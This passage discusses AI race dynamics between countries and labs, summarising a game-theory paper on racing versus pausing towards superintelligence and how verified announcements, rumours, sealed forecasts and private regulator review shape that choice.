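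*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a country can lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. The countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. They also race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence can be built, while moderate doubt about whether it can be built makes a pause rational in more cases. This suggests that a verified announcement such as "our AI now does our research" could be more dangerous than a verified ranking, because it would show every competitor that this is possible.

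In both models, whatever the players know is true. But labs that lack good information about rivals act on rumours, not as if they knew nothing. Some deliberately lean towards alarm, as Musk did when he wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. If labs usually overestimate their rivals' progress, checked evidence would calm them more often than it alarmed them, though it could make both sides hurry if a rival really was level.

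Even if the details stay secret, a reviewer's public verdict that a rival is close gives competitors the most important information. A sealed forecast reveals nothing to them until it is opened. A lab could also show its evidence to a regulator that keeps its verdict private. The officials who may have to act would then know whether the claim was sound, but the public would have to trust both the lab and the regulator.
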